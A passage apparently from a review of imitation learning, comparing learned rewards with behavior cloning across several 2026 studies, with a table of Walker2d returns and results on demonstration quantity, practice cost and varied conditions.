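A learned reward can work better than copying when there are few demonstrations. With 500 demonstrations instead of 4,000, PARED's policy had a win rate of 57.9% with fine-tuning alone, 64.6% with the learned reward alone, and 65.5% with both. The confidence intervals overlap slightly. The learned reward alone did better for adults, but fine-tuning first did better for children.

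The demonstrations still have to be good enough to learn from. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot. Its method, FA-OPD, learns a generative model of the demonstrations and uses it both as a discriminator that rewards expert-like behavior and as a source of suggested actions in the states the learner reaches. The table compares FA-OPD's return with that of two modern forms of cloning, averaged over four runs.

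| Demonstrator's return | Cloning with a diffusion policy | Cloning with a flow-matching policy | FA-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 265 | 247 | 218 | 99 |
| 1,966 | 1,270 | 1,342 | 2,093 |
| 2,662 | 1,710 | 1,579 | 2,618 |
| 4,654 | 1,815 | 1,747 | 4,061 |
| 5,357 | 2,091 | 2,014 | 4,287 |

When the demonstrator could barely walk, copying it worked better than learning a reward from it. With competent demonstrators, FA-OPD easily beat cloning and once outperformed the demonstrator. FA-OPD tied with cloning on a navigation task where the demonstrations already covered the simple route to the goal. The results support combining the reward with the suggested actions, since neither worked as well alone.

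Collecting more demonstrations sometimes helps more than practicing with a learned reward. Scherer and colleagues also fine-tuned pi-0.5 on 2,000 demonstrations per task instead of 200. Success on Nut Assembly rose from 22% to 54%, far more than practice with the learned reward achieved. But on Threading, success fell from 14% to 2%, while practice raised it to 92%. A program had generated these demonstrations from a small number of originals, so the same number of new human demonstrations might have helped more.

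The amount of practice needed varies widely. Generating text takes only computing time, and the cube-pushing robot needed 28 minutes. Zhu and Wang's best run with a learned reward used 76,800 practice episodes. Training on the teacher's scores for the student's actions used 15,360 and reached a higher success rate, 81.6% compared with 76.6%. If such scores are available, learning a reward instead may require much more practice. Zhu and Wang also didn't clone the 1,280 teacher episodes they had collected, so their experiment can't show that the learned reward beat copying. In one of their control runs, success during training briefly reached 42% with random rewards, so a temporary peak is not a reliable way to judge a reward.

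A good starting policy usually helps, especially when the clone also supplies the reward. Scherer and colleagues warn that with few demonstrations a weak clone slows learning, and that their method reinforces bad habits such as hesitation. But the initial success rate is a poor guide to how much practice will help. Threading started at 14% and improved greatly, while Nut Assembly started at 22% and hardly improved.

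A learned reward has an advantage over copying actions when conditions change, if the learner can train in the new conditions. Wan and colleagues tested this with a simulated hand that rotates objects, increasing the random variation in its starting positions and goals. With 1.5 times the original variation, FA-OPD still succeeded more than 95% of the time, while the cloned policies fell from 91% to about 82%. A learned reward was not enough by itself, since GAIL fell to about 50% with only slightly more variation than in the demonstrations. FA-OPD and GAIL also seem to have trained with the added variation, which the cloned policies could not do. The test therefore shows that adapting to new conditions helps, but it doesn't show that an old reward would remain correct if the dynamics changed, which AIRL's transfer tests were meant to establish.
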